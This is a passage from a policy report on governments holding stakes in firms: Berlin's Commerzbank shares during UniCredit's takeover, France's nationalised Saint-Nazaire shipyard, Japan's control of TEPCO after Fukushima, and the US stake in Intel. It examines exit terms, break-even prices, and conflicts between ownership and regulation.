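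On 3 September 2024 a steering committee of senior officials decided to cut the government's stake in Commerzbank to 12%. The government explained why in an answer to parliament, the Bundestag's *Veräußerung eines Aktienpakets des Bundes an der Commerzbank AG* (2024). It said that rescue measures were meant to be temporary and that the bank had been recovering since 2021. The rescue fund had paid about €26 a share on average, and more than 20 analysts had published price targets, all well below that, so the government saw no point in waiting for the shares to reach that price.

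The fund sold the shares on 10 September in an accelerated bookbuild, the overnight method that Britain used for its first sales of RBS and Lloyds. At about 5:30pm it signed a contract committing it to deliver the shares. At about 8pm officials learned that UniCredit had bid far more than anyone else. At 8:13pm a UniCredit executive telephoned Florian Toncar, the junior finance minister who chaired the committee, to say that her bank already owned other Commerzbank shares. By then the government could not call off the sale. UniCredit bought the whole block at €13.20 a share, against a closing price of €12.60, which brought its stake in Commerzbank to about 9%.

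The opposition Christian Democrats asked why the government had not split the block among several buyers. The government replied that EU state-aid rules left it little choice. A state that accepts less than a private seller would get may be subsidising the buyer, so the government could not safely exclude competitors or foreigners, or favour a bidder that promised to keep lending to German firms. Splitting the block would also have achieved little, because the other buyers could have resold their shares to UniCredit the next day and kept the profit. Later events supported this last point, as within two weeks UniCredit had secured rights to another 11.5% through financial contracts, without buying anything more from the state.

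### Why Berlin stopped selling

On 20 September the same committee resolved to sell no more shares until further notice, even to Commerzbank itself in a buyback. The government told the Bundestag that this supported the bank's strategy of staying independent. In the same answer it said that a state seller may not pursue political or strategic aims that a private seller would not have. The two positions are compatible only because the rules apply to sales, and EU law does not prohibit public ownership as such. Refusing to sell was therefore the only way ministers could still use the shares to influence who owned the bank.

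The state's refusal to sell also raised its stake in Commerzbank from 12% to 13.3%, because the bank bought back and cancelled other investors' shares while the state kept all of its own. Spain's stake in CaixaBank grew in much the same way.

Opposition to UniCredit crossed party lines. Chancellor Olaf Scholz, a Social Democrat, called its move "an unfriendly attack", according to a Reuters timeline carried by Euronext. His Christian Democrat successor, Friedrich Merz, wrote to Commerzbank's works council in May 2025 that the government was counting on a "strong and independent Commerzbank", Il Sole 24 Ore's *Merz* reported. In autumn 2024, however, the Christian Democrats had welcomed the state's withdrawal in principle, because the stake had never been meant to be permanent.

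### How UniCredit got control anyway

UniCredit raised its position in Commerzbank to about 28% by December 2024, just short of the 30% at which German law requires an offer to all shareholders. In March 2026 it announced a voluntary offer of 0.485 of its own shares for each Commerzbank share, which Pappelbaum (2026), in *Unicredit legt Angebot für Commerzbank vor*, valued at about €32.50. The state refused the offer on 16 June.

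Other large holders accepted the offer. According to Commerzbank's *FAQ on UniCredit's takeover offer*, shareholders tendered 17.6% of the bank, but much of that came from financial institutions linked to UniCredit, and only 2.7% of its institutional and retail investors took part. This may mean that ordinary investors disliked the price, but UniCredit still ended up with a claim on almost half the bank.

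Berlin then began to negotiate, and by mid-September it was asking UniCredit for guarantees (Euronews, *Germany seeks UniCredit guarantees over Commerzbank takeover*, 2026). On 18 November UniCredit's chief executive, Andrea Orcel, sent the finance minister, Lars Klingbeil, a letter committing to keep the combined German business's headquarters and stock-market listing in Frankfurt and to appoint Germans to UniCredit's own board. In return, Germany dropped its demand to name two members of Commerzbank's supervisory board, which appoints and oversees the managers (Gulf Times, *UniCredit, Germany reach deal on Commerzbank takeover*, 2026).

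On 3 December UniCredit's direct stake rose from 27.9% to 46.3%, or 49.65% including financial instruments, according to trend.at's *Unicredit erhöht Commerzbank-Anteil auf 46,3 %* (2026). Orcel has called a shareholders' meeting for 4 February 2027, where he wants to replace nearly all the shareholders' representatives on the supervisory board and become its chairman.

The German state still holds its 13.3%. Orcel wrote in his letter that the agreement "set the basis for the disposal of the government's stake", but Klingbeil did not commit to selling in his statement. The stake still gives the state some leverage. Major steps, such as a contract giving UniCredit the power to direct Commerzbank's management, need the support of three quarters of the capital voting at a shareholders' meeting. If UniCredit votes a 49.65% stake in favour, opponents need about 16.6% to block the step. With the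 state's 13.3%, they would need only a little over 3% from other shareholders.

### Berlin's reasons and the replies to them

The German Finance Agency's *Federal government rejects offer of UniCredit S.p.A. to exchange shares in Commerzbank* (2026) lists the official reasons for refusing. The government said the offer lacked an appropriate premium over the market price, and it objected to UniCredit's "aggressive approach". It also cited Commerzbank's importance as a lender to mid-sized German firms and as a major employer in Frankfurt.

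The reply on price is that UniCredit's buying had probably already raised the market price, so a small premium in May 2026 could hide a large gain since 2024. Commerzbank's management disputed that UniCredit had caused the gain. In *Letter to all shareholder of Commerzbank*, chief executive Orlopp (2026) pointed to a record result in 2025 and told shareholders that their shares were worth more than the offer.

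Lending is a more serious concern. In a question to the government, the Left group in parliament said that Commerzbank provided 30% of Germany's export finance, and that a foreign owner might cut lending in Germany first in a crisis. Holzamer and Arnold (2025), in *Commerzbank and Unicredit*, found that corporate customers had mixed feelings about the approach. But in October 2024 the government had itself played down the danger, telling the Bundestag that about 1,400 banks operated in Germany, that foreign investors were common among them, and that it had no sign that selling 4.49% of Commerzbank would weaken the supply of credit. That answer concerned a small stake, but the point about competing lenders also applies to a full takeover.

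UniCredit bought the Bavarian bank HypoVereinsbank in 2005, and the Left group said that two thirds of HypoVereinsbank's 26,000 jobs had disappeared since. Orcel argued that having an existing German business made UniCredit uniquely suited to the merger. The European Central Bank has long wanted larger banks that can compete with American ones, and has criticised politicians for blocking mergers. In April 2026 Merz agreed that Europe needed large banks but said that not every kind of takeover was welcome, according to Bloomberg's *Merz Slams ‘Hostile’ Tactics as Commerzbank Rejects Takeover Bid* (2026).

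The complaint about aggression has some basis. UniCredit built its first stake quietly, and Orcel told an Italian newspaper in September 2024 that a hostile takeover was not an option. Eighteen months later he launched a bid that Commerzbank's board opposed. But UniCredit had entered through an auction that the government designed, and had outbid everyone else.

### What the takeover was worth to taxpayers

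After the 2024 sale the fund had 142.2 million shares left. The government calculated the fund's break-even price in another answer, the Bundestag's *16 Jahre Bundesbeteiligung an der Commerzbank und die geplante Übernahme* (2024). The fund still had €4.35 billion outstanding and had received €1.58 billion in fees, dividends and interest, so it needed €2.77 billion, or €19.48 a share. Adding €1.8 billion in borrowing costs raised the break-even price to €32.13.

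| | Price per share | Value of the remaining 142.2m shares |
|---|---|---|
| Sale to UniCredit, September 2024 | €13.20 | €1.9bn |
| Market price, end of October 2024 | about €16.30 | €2.3bn |
| Break-even price without borrowing costs | €19.48 | €2.8bn |
| Break-even price with borrowing costs | €32.13 | €4.6bn |
| UniCredit's offer, valued in May 2026 | about €32.50 | €4.6bn |

Selling shares below the break-even price had raised that price for the remaining shares, as it had at General Motors. By the government's method, the break-even price would have been about €17.80 before the sale. Twenty months later, the offer was worth more than either of the government's figures, although another year and a half of borrowing costs would have raised the higher figure and dividends would have lowered it. For the first time since the rescue, the state could plausibly have sold its remaining stake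 without a loss.

UniCredit was paying in its own shares, so accepting the offer would have made the German state a shareholder in an Italian bank, and it would have had to sell again to exit. Yet the government's objection to the price undermines its case for keeping its Commerzbank shares. If the offer carried no real premium, the state had good reason to refuse the exchange, but it could have sold its shares on the market for about as much in cash.

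Stopping the sales in 2024 produced a paper gain of about €2.7 billion on the remaining shares by May 2026. Some of that came from better profits and some from UniCredit's pursuit of the bank, and nobody can separate the two precisely. By the same measure, the shares sold in September 2024 would have been worth about €1 billion more. The gain was a by-product, since the committee stopped selling to defend the bank's independence.

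The state may already have missed the best moment to sell. A bidder pays extra for shares that bring it control, and UniCredit will soon have control without the state's shares. It would now want them mostly because they could be used to help block its plans.

### Firm, managers or workers

For two years the government sided with Commerzbank's managers, who wanted the bank to stay independent, and said it supported their strategy. In August 2026 the supervisory board's chairman, Jens Weidmann, acknowledged that the stake was part of a rescue but wanted the state to remain a shareholder for the time being, according to *Weidmann* (2026), a report by the news agency dpa-AFX. Managers benefit from a shareholder that will not sell to a bidder who plans to replace them. In the end, Berlin did not protect them. Orcel has threatened the executives with a vote of no confidence, and trend.at reports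 that Orlopp is his main target.

The workers gained promises about procedure. Klingbeil cited commitments on employees' rights and on continued talks with the works council. The council's head, Sascha Uebel, said that existing labour agreements remained in force. UniCredit still plans to cut about 7,000 jobs. Some jobs would have gone even if Commerzbank had stayed independent, as it had announced 3,900 cuts of its own, mostly in Germany, in February 2025.

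The firmest commitments are to keep the headquarters and the listing in Frankfurt. These matter more to the city and to national pride than to employees whose branches close. The government might have obtained similar terms without any shares, since UniCredit wanted a smooth takeover, but a 13.3% stake that could help to block the deal made the government harder to ignore.

### Chantiers de l'Atlantique

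The French shipyard at Saint-Nazaire builds cruise ships and is the only one in the country that can build a hull the size of an aircraft carrier. The South Korean group STX had owned two thirds of the yard since 2008, and the French state owned the rest. When STX's shipbuilding arm went into receivership in 2016, a court in Seoul put its shares in the yard up for sale. Fincantieri was the only bidder, at €79.5 million.

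The Italian government held most of Fincantieri's shares through Fintecna, the company that had absorbed the remains of IRI. In spring 2017 the outgoing French government accepted a deal that gave Fincantieri slightly less than half of the yard and an Italian foundation a small stake. Emmanuel Macron's new government feared that the two would vote together and demanded an equal split between France and Italy. Rome refused. On 27 July the finance minister, Bruno Le Maire, announced that France would use its right to buy the shares first. He called the nationalisation temporary and said it was meant to gain time for a better agreement.

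The French government wanted guarantees on jobs and on the yard's capacity to build warships. Critics of the sale also worried that know-how would reach China, where Fincantieri had agreed to build cruise ships with a state-owned shipbuilder. Italian ministers answered that France had let a South Korean company own two thirds of the yard for years, and asked why it would trust a European partner less. Fincantieri had industrial experience and offered commitments on jobs. Its defenders could point out that the state's one-third stake already let France block major decisions.

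In September 2017 France and Italy compromised. Fincantieri would buy 50% for €59.7 million, and France would lend it another 1% for 12 years, with the right to take it back at set reviews if Fincantieri broke its promises. The price per share was what France had just paid, so the Treasury would have broken even on those shares. At that price the borrowed 1% was worth about €1.2 million, but the two governments had spent a summer arguing over it because it decided who had the majority. This suggests that control and prestige mattered far more to them than the sale price.

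The sale never closed. France and Germany asked the European Commission to examine it, and in October 2019 the Commission opened an in-depth investigation, concerned that a merger would reduce competition among the few yards able to build large cruise ships. The pandemic then stopped most cruises. In January 2021 the French and Italian governments let the agreement lapse. The French state kept about 84% of the yard and still held it in 2025. Most of the rest belonged to Naval Group, a warship builder that the state also controls, and employees and local firms owned a few per cent.

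The nationalisation protected the yard's location and its place in French defence more than it protected any particular managers. The workforce kept an owner with a reason to maintain employment, and the yard is due to build the hull of France's next aircraft carrier. Fincantieri might also have preserved the yard's jobs, location and defence role, as the 2017 terms required, but the sale fell through. Taxpayers gave up little as a result, because Fincantieri's price valued the whole yard at only about €120 million.

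### A reason with no agreed end

A willing private buyer is usually a sign that the state can sell an emergency stake. By September 2024, Commerzbank was profitable and a buyer was offering more than the market price for its shares, but the buyer's arrival led the government to keep its stake. When a state uses a stake to block a takeover, stronger demand for the shares gives it more reason to hold them.

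The takeover contests also did not settle when either state would sell its shares. Fincantieri's withdrawal in 2021 removed the threat that France had cited in 2017, but by then the state was holding the yard for its value to the navy. UniCredit has almost won, so Germany's shares can no longer keep Commerzbank independent. Klingbeil could now justify keeping the shares as a way to hold Orcel to his promises, but he has set no deadline for Orcel to fulfil them.

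The 2017 compromise came closest to an agreed end to the state's stake. It set a 12-year period, listed the promises and scheduled reviews at which France could check whether they were being kept. Those terms limited how long France could take back the 1% it had lent, but they did not oblige the state to sell its remaining third.

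## TEPCO: a state that owns a nuclear operator

The Japanese government took control of the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), the country's biggest electricity company, in July 2012, after the accident at its Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. The government still held more than half of the votes in December 2026, over 14 years later.

Like a failing bank or carmaker, TEPCO can lose a government's money, but it can also contaminate a region. The government's shares become more valuable when TEPCO's reactors run, yet a safety regulator can order the company to keep them shut, even though the state owns it. A government that bought into an AI company might face a similar conflict between the value of its shares and safety.

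### The rescue of 2012

An earthquake and tsunami struck Fukushima Daiichi on 11 March 2011, and three reactors melted down. TEPCO owed compensation to the people who had fled, and with its other reactors shut, it had to burn much more fossil fuel. Its net assets fell from ¥2.6 trillion before the accident to ¥0.5 trillion in March 2012, according to TEPCO's *Notice Regarding Issuance of Preferred Shares by Third Party Allotment* (2012).

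The government had already set up a fund, the Nuclear Damage Compensation Facilitation Corporation, to give TEPCO public money for compensating victims. On 31 July 2012 the fund paid ¥1 trillion ($12.8 billion) for new preference shares in TEPCO. AFP's *TEPCO receives $12.8 billion public bailout* (2012) described the purchase as an effective nationalisation.

Of that money, ¥320 billion bought shares that carried 50.11% of the votes. The other ¥680 billion bought non-voting shares, which the fund can exchange for voting ones if TEPCO resists reform. That would raise the fund's share of the votes to 75.84%, enough to change the company's articles without any other shareholder's support. TEPCO also agreed to obtain the fund's written consent before reorganising or issuing shares. The fund sends its own officials to work at TEPCO, and the two write the company's business plans together. The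 prime minister and the economy minister approve the plans.

The state's shares carry a low dividend, a quarter of a percentage point above the one-year interbank rate. TEPCO's policy is to pay no dividends, and it never has to make up those it skips. Unlike Lufthansa, TEPCO faces no rising cost that would push it to repay, and the state can profit only by selling its shares for more than it paid.

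### The conditions for giving up control

The fund agreed in 2012 to cut its share of the votes to below half if it was reasonably confident that TEPCO would complete its reforms, or if TEPCO was again raising money on its own in the public bond market. It would then recover its investment by selling shares on the stock market or back to the company. TEPCO hoped to return to the bond market in the second half of the 2010s.

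The agreement lets the fund decide whether either condition has been met, although it seems outsiders could check the second. The agreement sets no deadline, and the government faces no penalty for staying.

In January 2026 the fund decided to keep its majority. TEPCO's *Application for the Amendment of the Comprehensive Special Business Plan* (2026) restates the official policy of long-term state involvement in the Fukushima clean-up and early independence for the ordinary electricity business. The clean-up is hard to separate from the electricity business because the electricity business pays for it. TEPCO has been looking for partners to invest in the electricity business, but it has not formed a large alliance since it created the fuel and power company JERA with Chubu Electric in 2015. A partner would also have to accept that the state wants all its money back before the partner can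 leave.

### Paying for the accident

The state issues bonds to the fund, which cashes them to pay TEPCO's accident bills. Power companies and the national energy budget repay the money over the following decades. The economy ministry, METI, raised the limit on this support from ¥13.5 trillion to ¥15.4 trillion, as it explained in *Review of the Outlook for TEPCO's Compensation Costs and the Bond Ceiling* (2024). Dismantling the wrecked reactors is estimated to cost a further ¥8 trillion.

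| Cost | Estimate | Who is meant to pay |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation | ¥9.2tn | TEPCO and other power companies, through yearly levies |
| Dismantling the reactors | ¥8.0tn | TEPCO |
| Decontamination | ¥4.0tn | The fund, from gains on its TEPCO shares |
| Storage of contaminated soil | ¥2.2tn | The national energy budget |
| Total | ¥23.4tn | |

TEPCO is supposed to provide about ¥500 billion a year, ¥200 billion for compensation and ¥300 billion for dismantling. From fiscal 2017 to 2024 it averaged ¥427 billion a year, according to the *Fifth Comprehensive Special Business Plan* (2026), which the fund and TEPCO wrote. At the planned rates, the levies would cover compensation by about 2040, and the dismantling reserve would reach ¥8 trillion in the mid-2040s.

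These dates assume that the costs stop rising. In 2025 TEPCO booked a ¥903 billion loss for preparatory work that will take 12 to 15 years and must come before the large-scale removal of melted fuel. If compensation costs rise again, TEPCO can ask the fund for more money. This is a soft budget constraint like that of Italy's state firms, though cutting off the money would hurt the accident's victims.

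### The share price the plan needs

The cabinet decided in 2013 to pay for decontamination from the profit on the fund's TEPCO shares. The profit has to reach ¥4 trillion, about $25 billion at 2026 exchange rates.

The 2012 terms determine the share price this requires. The fund can convert its preference shares into ordinary shares at 90% of the market price, up to a maximum of ¥300 each. Its ¥1 trillion therefore buys 3.33 billion ordinary shares whenever the market price is above about ¥333. Other investors own 1.61 billion, so the fund would hold about two thirds of the company. To turn ¥1 trillion into ¥5 trillion, it must sell at an average of ¥1,500 a share. At that price, TEPCO would be worth about ¥7.4 trillion, close to the ¥7.5 trillion target in the fifth plan. The planners divide that target by 17, a typical price-to-earnings ratio, and conclude that TEPCO must earn roughly ¥450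 billion a year.

TEPCO's shares traded at ¥648 on 3 April 2026, according to Japan IR's *Certification of Revision of the Fifth Comprehensive Special Business Plan* (2026).

| | Share price | Value of the fund's shares | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-even price | ¥300 | ¥1.0tn | none |
| Market price, April 2026 | ¥648 | ¥2.2tn | ¥1.2tn |
| Price needed to pay for decontamination | ¥1,500 | ¥5.0tn | ¥4.0tn |

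The middle row is probably too favourable to the fund, because the fund would be selling twice as many shares as the public now holds, which would push the price down. Even without that fall, the price would have to rise to 2.3 times its April level. TEPCO reported a net loss of ¥454 billion in the year to March 2026 because of the Fukushima charge, after earning ¥161 billion the year before. In the fifth plan, the fund and TEPCO concede that they can see no path to the target.

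The target also makes exit harder. Britain hesitated to sell its RBS shares below the price it had paid. The Japanese state could probably sell at least some of its shares at a profit, but its target is five times what it paid. Selling at ¥648 would mean finding most of the decontamination money elsewhere, probably from taxpayers. As with Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government can avoid a painful decision by keeping the stake.

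### What a running reactor is worth to the state

TEPCO's hopes of higher profits depend heavily on Kashiwazaki-Kariwa in Niigata prefecture, the world's largest nuclear plant, with seven reactors and a capacity of nearly 8 gigawatts. TEPCO estimates that each running reactor there adds about ¥100 billion a year to its pre-tax profit. At 17 times earnings, one reactor's profit would add ¥1.7 trillion to the company's value, or about ¥340 a share, and the fund's shares would gain about ¥1.1 trillion. Tax would reduce this, but one reactor could still raise the value of the state's stake by roughly as much as the state paid for it. Units 6 and 7 together might supply about half of the decontamination money.

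TEPCO has spent more cash than it has brought in every year since fiscal 2018, and the planners expect no fundamental improvement even with both reactors running. The income from the reactors may not last either. *Reactor reboot at world's largest nuclear plant highlights flaws* (Yamaguchi 2026) reports that the plant is one of three in Japan whose cooling pools for spent fuel will fill up within five years.

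The state also has a financial reason to be careful. The 2011 accident cost about 20 times what the fund might gain from one reactor. But accident costs might come decades after a restart, or never, while the income begins within a few months. The state was exposed to these costs before it owned the shares, because it ended up paying when TEPCO was private.

### The regulator and the restart

The government and TEPCO were counting on income from reactor restarts early on. The business plan that ministers approved in May 2012 assumed that Kashiwazaki-Kariwa would resume operation from fiscal 2013, although the body that would have to approve restarts did not yet exist. World Nuclear News' *Utilities reject calls to abandon nuclear* reported that year that TEPCO was relying on restarts to improve its profits.

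The Nuclear Regulation Authority began work in September 2012. Its predecessor was part of METI, which also promoted nuclear power, and a parliamentary inquiry had blamed the accident on collusion among the government, its regulators and TEPCO. The prime minister appoints the new authority's five commissioners for fixed terms, with parliament's consent, and cannot freely dismiss them.

The authority approved the basic safety design of Units 6 and 7 in December 2017. It later learned that an employee had entered the control room on a colleague's pass, and that TEPCO had left broken intruder detectors without proper substitutes. In April 2021 it barred TEPCO from moving nuclear fuel at the plant, which made a restart impossible. The ban lasted 32 months. It would have cost TEPCO more than ¥500 billion if both reactors could otherwise have run throughout, but Niigata had not yet consented to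 a restart, so the real loss was probably far smaller. TEPCO's next business plan, which ministers approved in August 2021, made regaining public trust the first priority.

The authority lifted the ban in December 2023, around the time the government was adding ¥1.9 trillion to its support for TEPCO. That support gave the state a motive to want the ban lifted, but no evidence has emerged that the money influenced the commissioners.

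Lifting the ban did not lead to a quick restart, because Japanese operators customarily wait for the host prefecture's consent, though the law does not require it. TEPCO loaded fuel into Unit 7 in April 2024 and was still waiting more than a year later, when it shifted its efforts to Unit 6. It also offered the prefecture money for its economy. Niigata consented in late 2025, after seeking assurances from the national government on seven points. By November 2026, work had begun on 24 of about 50 planned shelters, and the state had finished none of 88 improvements to evacuation roads, according to Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *State Reports Progress on the Seven Points Niigata Confirmed* (2026).

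TEPCO started Unit 6 at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa on 21 January 2026, almost 13 years later than the first plan had assumed, and it entered commercial operation in April. Japanese rules require each plant to have a separate facility from which staff could keep a reactor under control after a terrorist attack. On 26 November 2026 TEPCO said it would revise the construction schedule for these facilities at Units 6 and 7 because workers had found uneven concrete, according to Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *Kashiwazaki-Kariwa Anti-Terror Facility Schedule to Be Revised* (2026). Haberler's *Japonya'da Kaşiwazaki-Kariwa 7. reaktörün faaliyeti bir yıldan fazla gecikecek* (2026) reported that Unit 7 will start more than a year late as a result. At the start of December 2026, only one of the plant's seven reactors was earning money for the state.

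### Ownership or energy needs

TEPCO's repayment plan could be evidence that the stake distorted government policy. The ministers who set energy policy also approve the company's plans for repaying the state, and since 2012 those plans have assumed a nuclear restart. The government also decided TEPCO's prices. In July 2012, the month it took control, it let the company raise household rates by an average of 8.46% (AFP 2012). TEPCO had described the rate rise, the bank loans and the share purchase as one indivisible measure.

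The rival explanation is that Japan imports nearly all its fuel and would want its reactors restarted whoever owned them. Proctor's *Reactor Restart Rekindling Japan's Nuclear Renaissance* (2026) describes the restart as part of a national effort to rebuild the nuclear fleet. In 2025 the cabinet warned that a shortage of low-carbon electricity could reduce economic growth, and Energy Connects' *Tepco to Sell Real Estate, Seek Partners in New Business Plan* cites growing demand from data centres. Yamaguchi also mentions an oil crisis in 2026, but it came too late to explain a policy more than ten years old.

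The government's treatment of other nuclear operators supports the second explanation. Unit 6 was the fifteenth reactor to restart since 2011, according to Nippon.com's *Mapa de las centrales nucleares de Japón en 2026*, and the other 14 belong to companies that the national government does not control. Kyushu Electric restarted the first reactor under the new safety rules in August 2015, more than ten years before TEPCO restarted one. Several of these companies also got rate rises in 2013, and METI had earlier granted TEPCO a smaller rise than the 10.28% it asked for.

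The regulator does not seem to have been gentler with TEPCO either. Kyushu Electric had to shut a reactor in 2020 after missing the deadline for its anti-terror facility, and the same rule is now holding up Unit 7. TEPCO's long wait is weaker evidence of severity than it looks, because its reactors are of the type that melted down at Fukushima, and no Japanese operator restarted one of those until late 2024. TEPCO was also responsible for its own security failures. Still, the regulator could easily have protected the state's investment in 2021 by accepting a promise of improvement, and it imposed a ban instead. Statistical studies of many regulated firms are a better test for favouritism than a single plant.

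The government's changes in nuclear policy also fit poorly with the idea that its stake drove its decisions. Six weeks after buying control of TEPCO, the government announced a goal of ending nuclear power in the 2030s, which would have destroyed much of the value of its new shares. A different party won the election that December and dropped the goal, although the state's shareholding had not changed.

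The stake may still have affected how hard the government pushed for Kashiwazaki-Kariwa. The plant would be a priority on energy grounds alone, given its size and the shortage of running reactors in eastern Japan, so the two motives are almost impossible to separate. The state's interest as an owner would be hardest to check in evacuation planning, because the Nuclear Regulation Authority does not review evacuation plans. Local governments and the national government are responsible for them, so TEPCO's controlling shareholder helped judge whether people near the plant could escape in time. The restart went ahead before any of the 88 road improvements was complete. The regulator does not review evacuation plans for privately owned plants either, but the national government does not own the companies that run them.

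## Intel and US Steel: American stakes taken without a crisis

Japan's government took control of TEPCO after an accident had ruined the company, but the US government became a shareholder in two firms in the summer of 2025 without any comparable crisis. It obtained a golden share in the steelmaker US Steel in June, and in August it agreed to take about a tenth of the chipmaker Intel. It got both stakes by using powers it already had over the firms. By early December 2026, no sale of either stake had become public, and the government had set no date for one.

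Intel was in poor shape, but private investors were still willing to put money in. The company lost $16.6 billion in the third quarter of 2024, and its share price roughly halved that year, according to *Verified Stockholder Derivative Complaint* (Paisner, 2026), an Intel shareholder's lawsuit over the stake. SoftBank, a Japanese investment company, agreed to buy $2 billion of Intel shares four days before the government's deal (Intel, 2025).

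### The terms at Intel

The government paid for its Intel stake with subsidies it had already awarded. The CHIPS Act of 2022 funds companies that make semiconductors in the United States. Under the Act, the Commerce Department agreed in November 2024 to give Intel up to $7.8 billion in stages as the company built and modernised factories in four states. A separate programme, Secure Enclave, had awarded Intel about $3 billion to make chips for defence and intelligence agencies. Intel's finance chief, David Zinsner, called the factory agreement "ironclad" that December. The department had paid $2.2 billion by March 2025, when the Trump administration held back the rest to renegotiate.

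On August 22, 2025, Intel agreed to issue 433.3 million shares to the department, 9.9% of the company, in return for the $8.9 billion still outstanding. Intel's securities filing, *Form 8-K* (2025), describes two batches. The department was to receive 274.6 million shares for $5.7 billion of factory funding. The other 158.7 million went into escrow, to be released at $20 each as the government makes the Secure Enclave payments. If it never makes some of those payments, it still gets half of the shares left in escrow for free, and Intel cancels the other half.

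The average price was $20.47 a share, which is the government's break-even price if the grants count as payment. President Trump wrote that the United States had "paid nothing", and in one sense he was right, because the government already owed Intel much of the money and had promised the rest. But the government also released Intel, as far as the law allowed, from its commitments under the factory agreement. According to Intel, the government also gave up its right to claw back the $2.2 billion it had already paid and its right to share in the factories' profits.

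Lawfare argues that this went against the spirit of the CHIPS Act. Intel had repeatedly delayed its Ohio plant, and the department could have tried to recover money if Intel missed its commitments. Instead, it paid sooner and accepted shares in place of a promise to build factories. This also changed officials' incentives. The grants gave them something to show only if Intel built the plants, but the shares gain value whenever investors become more optimistic about Intel, including when it saves money by building less.

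The government kept one protection for manufacturing, a warrant for another 240.5 million shares at $20 each. It can use the warrant only if Intel's ownership of its foundry business, the factories that make chips for Intel and for other companies, falls below 51%. The warrant expires in August 2030 and is the only part of the holding with an end date. It becomes a stronger deterrent as Intel's share price rises. If Intel had gone below 51% at the record price of June 2026, the government could have bought shares at a total discount of about $29 billion, at the other shareholders' expense. By early November the discount would have been about $9 billion. The warrant does not oblige Intel to build any particular plant.

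Trump said the country "fully owns and controls" its 10%, but the contract gives the government little control. The department has no board seat and no right to inside information. It must vote as Intel's board recommends, except on anything that would break the agreement or seriously damage Intel's relationship with the government. Richard Paisner, the shareholder who sued, sees the voting terms as favoring the directors, who could have issued non-voting shares but instead secured 9.9% of the votes for themselves. His objection has merit, because a passive government shareholder makes managers harder for other shareholders to remove, even though it doesn't interfere with them.

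### How the Commerce Department pressed for the deal

On August 7, 2025, Trump publicly demanded that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign over his ties to China. Tan went to the White House four days later. Trump later told reporters that Tan "walked in wanting to keep his job" and ended up giving the country $10 billion, according to WBHM's *Intel will give the U.S. government a 10% stake, Trump says*.

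Court papers unsealed in Paisner's lawsuit, which WIRED reported in November 2026, show that a Commerce Department lawyer, David Shapiro, made the offer by telephone about a week after the White House meeting. Intel's notes of a follow-up call record him warning Zinsner against the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation", because the president expected to announce the deal that Friday. According to a summary prepared for the directors, Shapiro accepted that they could refuse but said that refusing would have consequences he could not predict. He also suggested that they consider the value of having the administration on their side, including with customers (Stan, 2026, *‘Rejection will have consequences’*). The board's minutes describe the economic terms as unattractive in their current form, but the directors approved the deal two days later.

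Intel's lawyers reject the claim of extortion. They argue that the board negotiated and won better terms, including the immediate release of the grants. In an August 2025 filing, however, Intel warned investors that the government did not have to pay by any particular date. The money still seems to have come quickly. Intel was to issue the 274.6 million shares only as it received the factory money, and its *Form 8-K* (2025) of September 5 records that it had issued all of them by that date.

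Neither side's account is neutral. The notes and summaries come from Intel's side of the calls, and the directors now have a personal interest in showing that they bargained. But the notes were written by Intel's staff before anyone sued, and they fit with what Trump said in public. The board may have both bargained and felt threatened. The government was withholding billions of dollars, and by the end of June Intel had asked for $850 million that it said it had already earned.

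Paisner sued in Delaware's Chancery Court in March 2026, and the Commerce Department moved the case to federal court the next month, according to Bloomberg Law's *Intel’s Sale of 10% Stake to US Challenge Moves to Federal Court* (2026). Kahan and Rock had predicted that lawsuits against a government shareholder would take this route. In May, Intel, its directors and the department asked the judge, Richard Andrews, to dismiss the case, according to Justia's *Paisner v. Tan et al* (2026). The hearing is set for December 10, 2026. Paisner wants the court to cancel the government's shares, a kind of exit no other government in these cases has faced. Cancellation would return a holding worth about $25 billion to Intel's other shareholders.

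### From $61 billion to $24 billion without a sale

Intel's shares fell from a record close of $140.94 on June 22, 2026, to $56.28 on November 6 (Phillips 2026, *The Government's $37 Billion Intel Round Trip Is a Warning*). Journalists usually value the government's stake as if it held all 433.3 million shares, but it receives the shares in escrow only as it makes the Secure Enclave payments.

| Date | Share price | All 433.3m shares | The 274.6m issued outright |
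|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025, average price paid | $20.47 | $8.9bn | $5.7bn |
| June 22, 2026, record close | $140.94 | $61.1bn | $38.7bn |
| November 6, 2026 | $56.28 | $24.4bn | $15.5bn |
| November 27, 2026 | $57.40 | $24.9bn | $15.8bn |

On July 2 Trump told CNBC that he thought the government had made "60 or $70 billion" on the stake. Even at the record price ten days earlier, the stake was worth about $52 billion more than its $8.9 billion cost.

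The government could not have sold at the peak. The deal closed on August 27, 2025, according to Intel (2025), and the contract barred the government from selling any shares for a year after that, so the bar lifted in late August 2026. Intel had already registered the government's shares for resale, but the department was not obliged to sell them.

For about two months after that, the government could have sold well above the November price. Intel's shares fell 29% on October 30, the day after it published a disappointing forecast. Phillips reports that they still closed above $56.28 every day until November 4, so they must have been worth at least about $79 on October 29. At that price the 274.6 million shares would have raised close to $22 billion, before any discount to attract buyers, compared with $15.5 billion a week later. At the end of November, TechSpot's *Intel was told the government's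 10% stake wasn't up for negotiation* (2026) still listed all 433 million shares as the government's.

The government lacked the usual reasons to delay selling its Intel shares, though keeping them was not obviously a mistake, since nobody in September knew what Intel would forecast in October. Britain hesitated to sell its RBS shares because they were worth less than it had paid, and the US Treasury had the same problem at General Motors. Intel's shares were worth several times their cost when the bar lifted, they traded freely, and the company was not being rescued. When the Treasury had a profit on its AIG shares, it sold them all within two years.

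The administration may be keeping its stake for the same reason it gave for taking it, that Intel matters to national security. That argument is as true with the shares at $140 as at $20. A sale could also embarrass the administration, because customers deciding whether to trust Intel's factories might think the government had lost confidence in the company. Both explanations are inferences.

After the first year, the contract also lets the government transfer shares only in "broadly-syndicated offerings", in which a group of banks sells to many investors at once. That appears to rule out a private sale to one of Intel's competitors, as well as the daily stock market sales that worked well for Lloyds and NatWest. The terms make it harder for one buyer to take a whole block, as UniCredit did in Germany's overnight auction of Commerzbank shares. But they leave the government with a few large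 sales, each with a date and a price that opponents can attack.

### Did the stake bring Intel favours?

Shapiro's remark about customers is the closest thing to a documented offer of favour. It shows that an official presented the government's goodwill as part of what Intel would get for its shares. The papers concern August 2025, so they cannot show whether officials later pressured anyone to buy Intel's chips or invest in the company.

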